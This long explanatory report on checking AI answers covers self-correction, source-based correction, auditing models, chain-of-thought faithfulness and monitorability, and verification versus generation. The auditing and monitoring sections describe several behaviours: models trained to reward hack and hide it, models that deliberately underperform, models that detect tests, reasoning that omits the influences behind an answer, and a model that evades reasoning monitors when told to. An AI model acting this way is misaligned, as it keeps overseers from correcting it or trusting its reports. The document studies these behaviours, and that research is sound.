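| Llama-3.1-70B revises itself, yes-or-no questions (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |
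| Second model re-solves everything, GSM8K (Xia) | 95.6% | 22.4% | 3.7% | −2.6 | 86% |
| Guarded repair, worst of four runs, GSM8K (Xia) | 95.6% | 20.7% | 0.16% | +0.8 | 99.2% |

Guarded repair fixes a slightly smaller share of the errors than re-solving everything. It comes out ahead because it breaks so few right answers.

Harm rates are hard to compare across papers because the papers use different denominators. Xia and *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) divide the number of broken answers by all answers, while Zhang divides it by the answers that were right at first. This makes little difference when the model is accurate. But the 44 answers that Llama-3.1-8B broke are 19.1% of the answers it first got right and only 3.3% of all its answers, so the second figure makes a destructive step look fairly safe.

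Xia's rules work because each problem has a single number as its answer and is solved by arithmetic that a program can check. Nobody has comparable rules for contracts. A program could check that the clause a model cites exists and contains the quoted words, but passing this check would be much weaker evidence for a new answer than a correct calculation.

### Correcting answers against sources

Where a program can't verify the reasoning, it can compare the answer with a document. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested this with 160 questions about heart disease and four European treatment guidelines. One model answered from memory. A cheaper model split the answer into single claims, compared each with passages retrieved from the guidelines, and flagged any it judged contradicted. The first model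 then rewrote the flagged claims, up to three times. The researchers ran every question three times under each of four retrieval methods, producing 1,920 final answers.

The flags were also checked by hand, which is unusual. Of 606 flagged claims, 284 were real errors, 235 agreed with the guideline, 50 were correct according to another source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. Fewer than half of the flags were correct, so counting every flag as a caught error would overstate the system's success about twofold.

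False alarms can make answers worse because the first model has to change a claim that was already correct. It may make the claim wrong, or weaken it until the checking model stops flagging it. After all the corrections, 49 flagged claims in the final answers were real errors, and the correction step had introduced 17 of them (35%).

Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, still contained a real error, but they counted only errors the checking model had flagged. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the model's verdicts found five wrong. One of them gave a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute, where the guideline has 170. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong, or about 450 claims, nearly one for every four answers. The estimate is very uncertain, with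 a range of 95 to 963 claims, but even the low end is higher than the number of errors behind the 1.7% figure.

Running the checks more than once finds more errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the distinct errors that the audit confirmed, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Repeating the checks is cheap, at less than two cents per answer for each run, but it also produces more false alarms. A second, stronger checking model could filter out some of them, although it repeated 113 of the first model's 235 false alarms.

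*HYPER* (2026) describes a different design for medical exam questions. A model gives a provisional answer, and the system then searches for documents with several queries based on it. When the provisional answer was right, the final answer was wrong 8.1% of the time. One of the queries looks for evidence that supports the provisional answer. This query apparently protected right answers without making the system more likely to confirm wrong ones. When the researchers removed the documents it had found, the share of right answers that became wrong rose to 10.6%, while the system confirmed wrong answers as often as before.

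### Keeping the sound part of a solution

A wrong solution often begins with correct steps. In one GSM8K problem, a boy has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the question is how likely a random card is to be water. A model correctly calculated that he started with 90 cards and had 32 water cards left. It then added the 14 new cards to the 90 but did not subtract the 8 lost ones, so it divided 32 by 104 and answered 31%. A reviser that keeps the first two steps has to redo only the rest, and gets 32/96, or 33%.

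*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding where to cut. A scoring program gives each step a risk score, and the method keeps every step before the first whose score exceeds a threshold. In the card problem, the threshold was 0.156 and the faulty third step scored 0.473.

They set the threshold with a collection of solutions in which somebody has already marked the errors. For each possible threshold, they count the solutions in which the kept part would contain a marked error. If there are n solutions and k such failures, they require

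(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the risk they are willing to accept, and they choose the highest threshold that meets this condition. With 99 marked solutions and a risk of 5%, at most 4 may fail. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next solution fails too. If that solution comes from the same mix as the marked ones, the chance that its kept part contains an error is at most 5%.

This holds however bad the risk scores are, because the method keeps very little when the scores are useless. But the 5% is an average over all solutions, and Cheung and colleagues found that the risk tended to be higher for the longest solutions and harder problems. It also covers only errors that the people or programs marking the solutions would have noticed, and it does not cover the final answer.

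To test whether the method helps with repair, they gave four models the kept steps from solutions to two sets of maths problems and asked them to finish. They compared this with giving the model only the question, giving it the whole faulty solution, and using a blocking rule that keeps all of the solution or none. Keeping the early steps beat every alternative in five of the eight combinations of model and problem set, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. In the other three, it was about 1 point worse than the best alternative. The Llama model did worse on both sets, possibly because a related model had written the original solutions and Llama tended to repeat their mistakes.

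Cutting the solution early enough matters most. Compared with seeing only the question, models did about 6 points better when the kept part of a wrong solution ended at or before the first error, and 20 points worse when it included an error labelled as sound.

### Changing the input

Users can also get a better answer by changing the model's input instead of editing its output, often just by adding information. In an experiment from *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), models that had learned false statements in training wrongly claimed that there had been an arrest. When the researchers added the correct legal distinctions to the prompt, none of the 12 answers made that claim, although three still gave the wrong number of charges and one invented extra legal categories.

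GlitchPatch changes the input but keeps the wording of the text the same. Models cannot properly handle some entries in their vocabulary, called glitch tokens. One model described a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome", but correctly described a library of icons when the user wrote "fort awesome".

Software builds a long token by merging shorter pieces according to fixed rules. If the rule that produces a faulty token is deleted, the model receives the pieces instead, but normal tokens that depend on the same rule can break. For example, the faulty token "rastructure" is also a stage in building "Infrastructure", which works well in another model that Tang and colleagues tested. When they deleted the rules in Llama-3.1-8B, they fixed 36.8% of its 22,026 faulty tokens but broke 9.7% of its 106,230 normal ones. The number of faulty tokens rose by about 2,200 because, as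 with the 98% model, there were more good items to break than bad ones to fix.

Tang and colleagues therefore leave the rules unchanged. For each glitch token, they search in advance for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text, test whether the model handles it properly, and save it in a table. When the glitch token appears in a user's text, the software swaps in the saved sequence. Across ten models, this fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 70.7% for the best method that alters the model. Preparing the table took at most about two hours on eight graphics processors.

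The harm rate for normal tokens is zero by design, because the software never swaps them. A swap could still affect the words around it, but accuracy on questions about neighbouring words changed by at most 0.2 points. The definition of a faulty token is broad and covers any token the model fails to repeat, spell or count the letters of. On more practical tasks involving these tokens, such as copying a text or answering a question about a name, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so about a third of the answers were still wrong. The table also fits only one version of one model, so the provider has to rebuild it after every update.

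This method can be so precise because a vocabulary is a finite list and the researchers tested every entry, whereas no one can list all the contracts a model might misread.

For questions like that, improving the request may help more than correcting the answer. In *Ask Before You Answer*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that does both, using 405 tasks involving people's chats, logs and documents. Before answering, the model lists what the user wants, including rules from earlier in the conversation, and what it has to look up. It then checks its draft against the same list and patches any faults, but the system accepts the patch only if it passes a series of fixed tests. The system solved 21.0% of the tasks on average across four models, compared with 14.6% when the models answered directly.

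Qi and colleagues then measured how much each stage contributed on one of the models, GPT-6-Luna. A fixed set of instructions for answering raised the share of requirements met by 3.8 percentage points, and the questions asked beforehand added another 1.6. Together these made up 89% of the gain, which leaves about 0.7 points for the checking and repair afterwards. If the same holds for contracts, the manager would gain more by first asking the model to list every provision that restricts termination, including those in the annexes, than by adding a program to correct its "yes".

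## The case for auditing the reasoning

After the company's second program has changed "yes" to "only if the supplier is in breach", the manager still does not know why the model missed the annex. The model may have lost one cross-reference in a long document, or it may output "yes" for any contract with a notice clause near the front. A model with that habit could have answered all 300 of the company's earlier questions correctly if none of those contracts had a restriction at the back, but it will be wrong about the next contract that has one. An audit is meant to expose the habit before then.

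Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a case in which Gemma-3-27B, an openly available model, had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first value, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the model had apparently relied on the parameter names.

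Most programmers choose names that fit what a function does, so a model that relies on the names will usually be right and will score well on tests of well-named functions. The experiment with a and b shows which functions it will get wrong.

Supporters of audits argue that a model that is right for a bad reason will fail on other questions, and that only examining its reasoning can reveal this in advance. This is slightly overstated, because a tester who happened to include a badly named function would have found the fault from the answers alone. But a theory about the model's reasons can suggest tests that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

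Auditors look for those reasons in three ways:

- They read the chain of thought.
- They examine internal representations, which are the numbers the network computes between the input and the output.
- They probe behaviour, which means changing the input and recording how the output changes, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested auditors with a game. They trained a model to reward hack, or score well on a training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure, and then trained it not to disclose this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them discovered what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this result with another game from 2025, in which auditors who could only question the models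 failed to identify the ones that underperformed on purpose.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They gave each copy of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users' mistakes or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to reveal it, for a total of 56 models. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and an audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

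| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's side of a conversation, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue an answer that somebody else began, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
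| Altering the model's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods probe behaviour, using prompts written by a second AI model. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these methods did no better than ordinary chat. One success involved the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. When that model had to write the user's messages, it often produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent checked how the model treated people from different companies and discovered the favouritism.

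Tools that read or alter the model's internal numbers helped with some models. In one version of a model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal numbers down into features people can label. But with varied prompts, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Honesty steering did worse than using no tool because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those.

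The audits worked least well on models that learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against disclosure. Success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their models a future commercial model would resemble. They also think faults put in by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that develop more gradually. But a more capable auditor might do better.

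A clean audit is therefore fairly weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 4.5%. If it finds 22%, the chance only falls to about 8%.

### Reading the internal representations

Probing has a particular weakness, which is that a model may behave well because the situation looks like a test. An auditor who sees only the answers can't distinguish this from ordinary good behaviour. A method that Anthropic published in July 2026 can sometimes do so. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens, and it works like this:

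1. At each layer, the model's state at a given token is a long list of numbers, h. A small change in h changes the final layer's numbers, both for this token and for later ones. The derivative ∂h_final/∂h measures by how much.
2. The researchers average this derivative over many positions in a thousand texts. The result is one table of numbers per layer, J. Averaging removes what is peculiar to a single text and leaves the general tendency.
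3. To read a state, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last operation, which turns the final layer's numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this state tends to make the model produce, now or later, though it may not produce them this time. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, these tokens included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the output.

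In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the list when the model's output did not state any such strategy. Sometimes the list contained "fake" or "fictional", an apparent sign that the model had detected the test. When the researchers suppressed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before. They also found "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the programs that score answers during training, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

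The suppression experiments are the most convincing part, because they show that the representations affected behaviour. A word in the list shows only that a concept is active, and an auditor could easily read too much into it. The lens also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and misses most of what the network represents. If the manager's auditor found the word "annex" in the list, she would know that the model had registered the annex, but not whether it had applied the restriction.

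Karvonen and colleagues tested how much such tools help predict a model's everyday behaviour. They gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, such as renaming max and min, and asked how likely the change was to alter the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal numbers. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied, and this held for agents from three companies. The tools usually detected both the changed feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. In cases where the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's output included an explicit statement of this only 0.6% of the time.

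The Jacobian lens was not among the three. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that an auditor who can change the prompt doesn't need to predict the result, because she can run the experiment. Running it is the better method for a question like the manager's. Internal tools are more useful when the auditor has no theory to test yet, or suspects that the model behaves differently during tests.

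### Scoring each step

Auditors who read the chain of thought can check whether the argument is sound, and often it is flawed even when the answer is right. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) rated 10,734 written solutions from three small models and classed between 50% and 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model, as resting on flawed reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of solutions to 455 mathematical olympiad problems. The analysis found that when OpenAI's o1 had the right final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time, and for DeepSeek R1 the figure was 0%. Both models are much older than the ones behind the proofs of autumn 2026, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. But they show that a correct final answer can be a poor sign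 of a correct solution, perhaps because a model can often guess a formula from a few small cases.

Faulty reasoning can look sound. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a test of 38 models on questions from a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading extra passage. The passage lowered the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1% but left the form of the responses intact. Someone who skims the working for coherence will miss the errors, so an auditor has to check the individual steps.

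In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a program at OpenAI to score each step of a solution. Developers commonly trained scoring programs on final answers alone, a method called outcome supervision, which teaches the scorer to approve a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. In process supervision, people mark each step as right, wrong or unclear, and the scorer learns from those marks. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

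Their scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. A ten-step solution with 0.99 for every step scores about 0.90. If the estimate for one step drops to 0.2, the score falls to about 0.18, and the reader can see which step lowered it.

Lightman and colleagues tested the step scorer by having a model write many solutions to each problem and letting the scorer choose one. The chosen solutions had the right final answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, the step scorer's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two scorers had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a smaller scale, training both on the same solutions, and step scoring again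 did better. An earlier study of easier, grade-school problems had found little difference between the methods.

These results all measure whether the final answer was correct, so they show that checking the steps helps to select correct ones, but not how often the chosen solutions were sound throughout.

Human marking is expensive, so researchers have since looked for other sources of marks. One method judges a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) derives the marks from proofs in Lean and uses them to train a scorer that reads ordinary mathematical prose. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned scorer is itself opaque, and that another model can learn to score well without reasoning well. This is a good reason to check the scorer's marks against those from people or Lean on a sample of solutions.

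Steps that all pass may still be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. If the model answers "yes" because the manager's emails make it obvious that she wants to leave, but writes a neat argument from the notice clause, a scorer might find no fault with the argument.

### The hint test

To find out whether the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer, researchers plant an influence of their own. For the contract, it would go like this:

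1. The auditor asks the question and records the answer, say "no".
2. She asks again, adding that the finance director thinks the answer is "yes".
3. If the answer is still "no", she discards the case. If it has changed to "yes", she takes the hint to be the cause.
4. She looks for the hint in the chain of thought. If the text presents the "yes" as the result of reading the clauses and never mentions the director, she counts it as unfaithful.

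Chen and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives their main results: the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then tested 12 openly available models on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases the answer changed to that option, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with little relation to size. The kind of hint mattered a lot:

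| Hint | Share of changed answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure, but this doesn't show that models have become much more faithful since 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, the program that judged the reasoning used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model. Judging the same 10,276 cases in a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The rates are useful for comparing hints or models within one experiment, but they don't measure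 how often people can believe written reasoning in general.

People who see only the final response learn much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final responses did. If the manager's software hid the chain of thought, she would usually not find out that the director's opinion had affected the answer.

Many models now also read emails and files, where an influence may be harder to spot. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 newer open models on questions with two defensible sides, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. They put information about the user's preferences in either the user's message or a tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw emails and notes. Among the answers that matched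 those preferences, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer it from raw material. The gap between the user's message and the tool was 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. The manager's emails are the kind of material for which the reasoning was least informative.

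### What silence about a hint means

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that in such tests the model might have given the same answer without the hint. Suppose a model switches to one of the three other options 9% of the time when asked the same question again. About 3% of its answers would then change to the hinted option by chance. If 30% change to that option in the test, about a tenth of those changes were not caused by the hint, and reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is accurate in those cases.

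The problem may be larger in the study by Gema and colleagues. Each question had only two sides, and the answers took the preferred one in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. The study excluded questions on which the model took a firm position without the cue, but some of the remaining answers would probably have matched the preference without it. If preferences that arrive through a tool also influence the answer less, this would explain part of the gap. Repeating each question many times, with and without the cue, would show how much of the gap this explains.

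Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise a different objection. They think a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can describe everything in a large computation. In their hint test of three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning counted as unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to the same texts, both of which check whether the answer changes. One replaces the reasoning with three dots, and the other trains the model to forget a single step. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful texts passed one of these tests.

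This shows that the reasoning often affects the answer, but that doesn't help an auditor much. A professor's opinion can influence the answer through a chain of thought that argues for the professor's option without mentioning the professor. Anyone who reads it will think the argument was made independently of the professor's opinion.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought per question. For one model with the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the models often leave the hint out for lack of space. However, if each chain mentions the hint 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. An auditor who wants to know what influenced a particular answer has only the one chain that came with it. Their objection does establish that a missing hint is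 not proof of a made-up argument.

### Monitoring without full faithfulness

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful. If it contains "the user wants to leave, so I'll say yes", the manager knows enough to distrust the answer, even if much of the reasoning is missing. Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable to the degree that a reader, usually another program, can use it to detect a property of interest, such as reward hacking. Monitorability therefore depends on the reader as well as the text.

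*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to expect that a model's written reasoning can be monitored: models tend to write down their reasoning even when they could do without it. For example, models that cheated on a task have written sentences such as "Let's hack". This tendency may not last.

The other reason is necessity, and it depends on how the transformer, the usual network, works. While the model computes one token, information passes through the layers in one direction, so the layers limit the number of consecutive steps. A late layer's result can return to an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A calculation that needs more steps has to pass through the text, just as a person doing long division has to write down the remainders.

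If the most dangerous plans need long reasoning, some of that reasoning must be in the chain of thought. That doesn't guarantee that people can understand it, though Korbak and colleagues expect they usually can, because models learn from human writing. But a model could write harmless-looking text and do the incriminating reasoning within its layers. Some serious harms may also need hardly any reasoning.

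The argument limits what the hint tests show. A model can pick the professor's option without writing out any steps, so a low acknowledgement rate is evidence only about its propensity to acknowledge the hint. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise distinguishes tasks hard enough to make written reasoning a necessary part of the computation. The manager's question probably falls in between, because the model may need written steps to trace a right of termination through several cross-references but does not need them to tell her what she wants to hear.

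Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile. They warned that developers could lose it through new kinds of network or through training that changes the written reasoning. They urged developers to measure how well the reasoning can be monitored and to publish the results.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, than in GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra could control its written reasoning better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The more detailed model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

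Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows much more about what the model can do when instructed than about what it does in normal use. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and Astra behaved better than Sol overall in its other tests. But monitoring is most valuable when those other tests have missed something. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

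Astra also uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. This lets the model take more steps without writing anything down, which weakens the argument from necessity. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow any of the reasoning. They did not claim that the technique had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor.

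### What would settle the question

Researchers need to know what caused a system's answers to measure how far its written reasoning can be believed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that experiments with a known "ground truth" are still tied to particular tasks, so their results may not hold on other tasks.

A better experiment could start from the method of Karvonen and colleagues. Researchers would take questions that people actually ask, edit them in many ways, and run each version repeatedly to see which edits change the answer. They would then show some readers the question and the answer, and others the chain of thought as well, and have both groups predict the effect of each edit. If readers with the chain of thought predicted nearly every edit that changed the answer, and readers without it did much worse, people would have good reason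 to believe written reasoning on questions of that kind. If both groups did equally well, reading the chain of thought would not have helped. The researchers would have to include tasks that the model can't do without writing, and models with an incentive to conceal their reasons.

Parts of such an audit have been tried, with mixed results. Gema and colleagues tested whether two monitoring programs could detect answers tailored to a preference. Access to the chain of thought clearly helped the stronger program only when the preference was in the user's message, but it helped the weaker one in both settings. Karvonen and colleagues found many cases where the cause of a model's behaviour was hard to predict even with access to the chain of thought.

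The experiment would also have to be large. To show that readers miss fewer than 1% of the influences that decide an answer, researchers would need about 300 known cases without a single miss, using the formula applied to the manager's contracts. After the change from Sol to Astra, they could not assume the result would hold for the next model.

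## Can answers be checked where no formal test exists?

Lean can check a proof too long for anyone to read because somebody has stated the theorem in a formal language. Nobody can do this for the manager's contract, or for most questions in medicine, policy or research. A person has to judge those answers, and asking the model saves little time if judging its answer takes as long as working one out. Researchers disagree about how often judging is quicker. They have mostly debated this for research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, because a leading plan is for AI systems to do much of that research while people review it.

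### Checking and producing

Jan Leike (2022) argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play. Shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and employers can judge their staff in far less time than doing the work themselves would take.

Leike thinks research, too, is easier to check than to produce. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. In an experiment at the conference, separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

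That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²), and two committees can agree and both be wrong. Still, the reviewers did better than chance while spending about a hundredth as much time as the authors.

Leike accepts that there are exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. When he used this example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can verify one but only the owner of the secret key can make it. Leike also counts nutritional supplements as an exception, because buyers can't tell what is in a pill without expensive lab equipment, and the market is full of bad supplements.

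John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks hidden faults like these are common. He has often sat at a desk until his neck hurt, and only then realized that the screen was at an awkward angle. A buyer can check in a few seconds that a chair holds their weight, so it is easy to have someone else make one that does. But easily checked properties seldom include everything the buyer cares about, and Wentworth expects the same to be true of AI systems and of research into them.

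His critics reply that the main thing about a chair is that you can sit on it, and that people have no trouble using thousands of products they could not have made. This is true, but it doesn't help someone who needs one of the other properties.

Claims that something exists are often quick to check, but claims that there are no exceptions usually are not. The manager's contract involves both kinds. If the model answers "yes" and cites the notice clause, she can find that clause in a minute, but she has to read the whole contract to establish that nothing else in it takes the right away. If the model answers "no" and cites the annex, she is nearly done once she has read the annex.

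### Two results from computer science

Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Leike cites this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, to support his view. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an online forum post, objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

The post offers a counterexample from outside that class. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since it can just print a word and stop. But checking whether a given program halts is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved has no general solution. If a method worked for every program, someone could write a program that runs the method on its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts, running forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". Either way, the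 method is wrong about that program.

This rules out a method that works on every program, but it may still be possible to check the programs people want. One reply to the post points out that a customer who orders a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for another. The manager can likewise send back an answer that cites no clauses.

Sending things back works less well against a program designed to look as if it obviously halts. The same commenter expects that another person could usually point out the trick, and has found that laypeople quickly recognise the hidden attacks in a deceptive-code contest once shown where to look. Another commenter objects that people would mostly overlook undetectable tricks even if they were common, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. The first commenter answers that people can look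 for tricks that take one hour or ten hours to recognise, and see how the difficulty grows.

A more recent theorem concerns systems that people assume never to err. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trust it if they assume that it is accurate.
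- It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

They prove that no system can have all three. For any system A that judges whether programs always halt, they construct a special program, G:

1. G receives a program P and a record of one run of A.
2. It checks whether the record is a genuine run in which A concluded that P always halts. If not, G stops.
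3. If it is, G runs P on the same two inputs and then outputs something different from P's output.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only after A has correctly concluded that P halts. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument, but A can never conclude that G halts. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of A's run, and G would have to output something different from its own output. So A has to answer "don't know" when asked whether G halts, even though its users can settle the question.

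Retraining the system to recognise G doesn't help, since the new system has a G of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that give probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones. If such a system always finishes its work, there is a program on which it always abstains, even though that program halts with a probability of at least 99%.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because G is constructed only to make A fail. A system could answer "don't know" about G and still be right about every existing contract. Panigrahy and Sharan call the result worst-case. The theorem also doesn't show that users who trust A are wiser than it is, because their proof that G halts depends on their assumption that A never errs. If A wrongly concludes that some program halts, G may run forever. Neither the theorem nor the halting problem establishes how often people can check ordinary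 answers, so they have to learn that from experience in each field.

### Which fields are easy to evaluate

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know if a string theory textbook is accurate can study the book or find out who wrote it and how. Most people do some of both. A scientist who reviews a colleague's paper usually has good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right, but she seldom has comparable evidence about an AI system. If she reads a paper by each equally carefully, she therefore has less reason to believe the AI system's results.

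For Carlsmith, evaluating the process means predicting how a system will generalise. People observe the system on questions where they can check the answers well, and estimate how it will behave where they can't. Track records and audits such as the hint tests help with this estimate. People have to rely on it more when their check on the output is weaker.

He also ranks fields by how well people can evaluate work in them:

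1. In "number-go-up" fields, the main question is whether one clear figure has improved, such as how well a model predicts text.
2. In "normal science", which includes physics, biology and mathematics, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts and whether the mathematics is correct. These questions are fuzzier, but experts have reached a lot of consensus on them.
3. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people can only think and argue. They never get to see the answer afterwards, and the same disagreements last for generations.

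Alignment research has parts of all three kinds. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating the experimental part, because people could judge it about as well as they judge biology. He would then use the automated researchers to test and improve ways of judging the conceptual part. He admits that these tests are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where people agree less about which work is good.

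The manager's question probably belongs between normal science and conceptual research. She can't run an experiment on a contract, but a court sometimes decides who was right, which doesn't happen in philosophy.

### Tests that give the wrong result

Even in fields that measure progress by a score, the score can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, is a set of 500 programming tasks with automatic tests that check whether each solution works. Developers used it to compare their models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop using it, partly because models had seen some of the tasks during training.

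According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder, OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set), the tests rejected correct solutions. A model could fail one of these tasks with a correct solution of its own, but would pass if it reproduced the official solution from its training data.

OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then reviewed that set too, using software that examined the models' attempts and failures and flagged tasks that were probably faulty.

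Examining failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it is less likely to reveal tests that are too lenient, because a model passes those and people have little reason to examine a pass.

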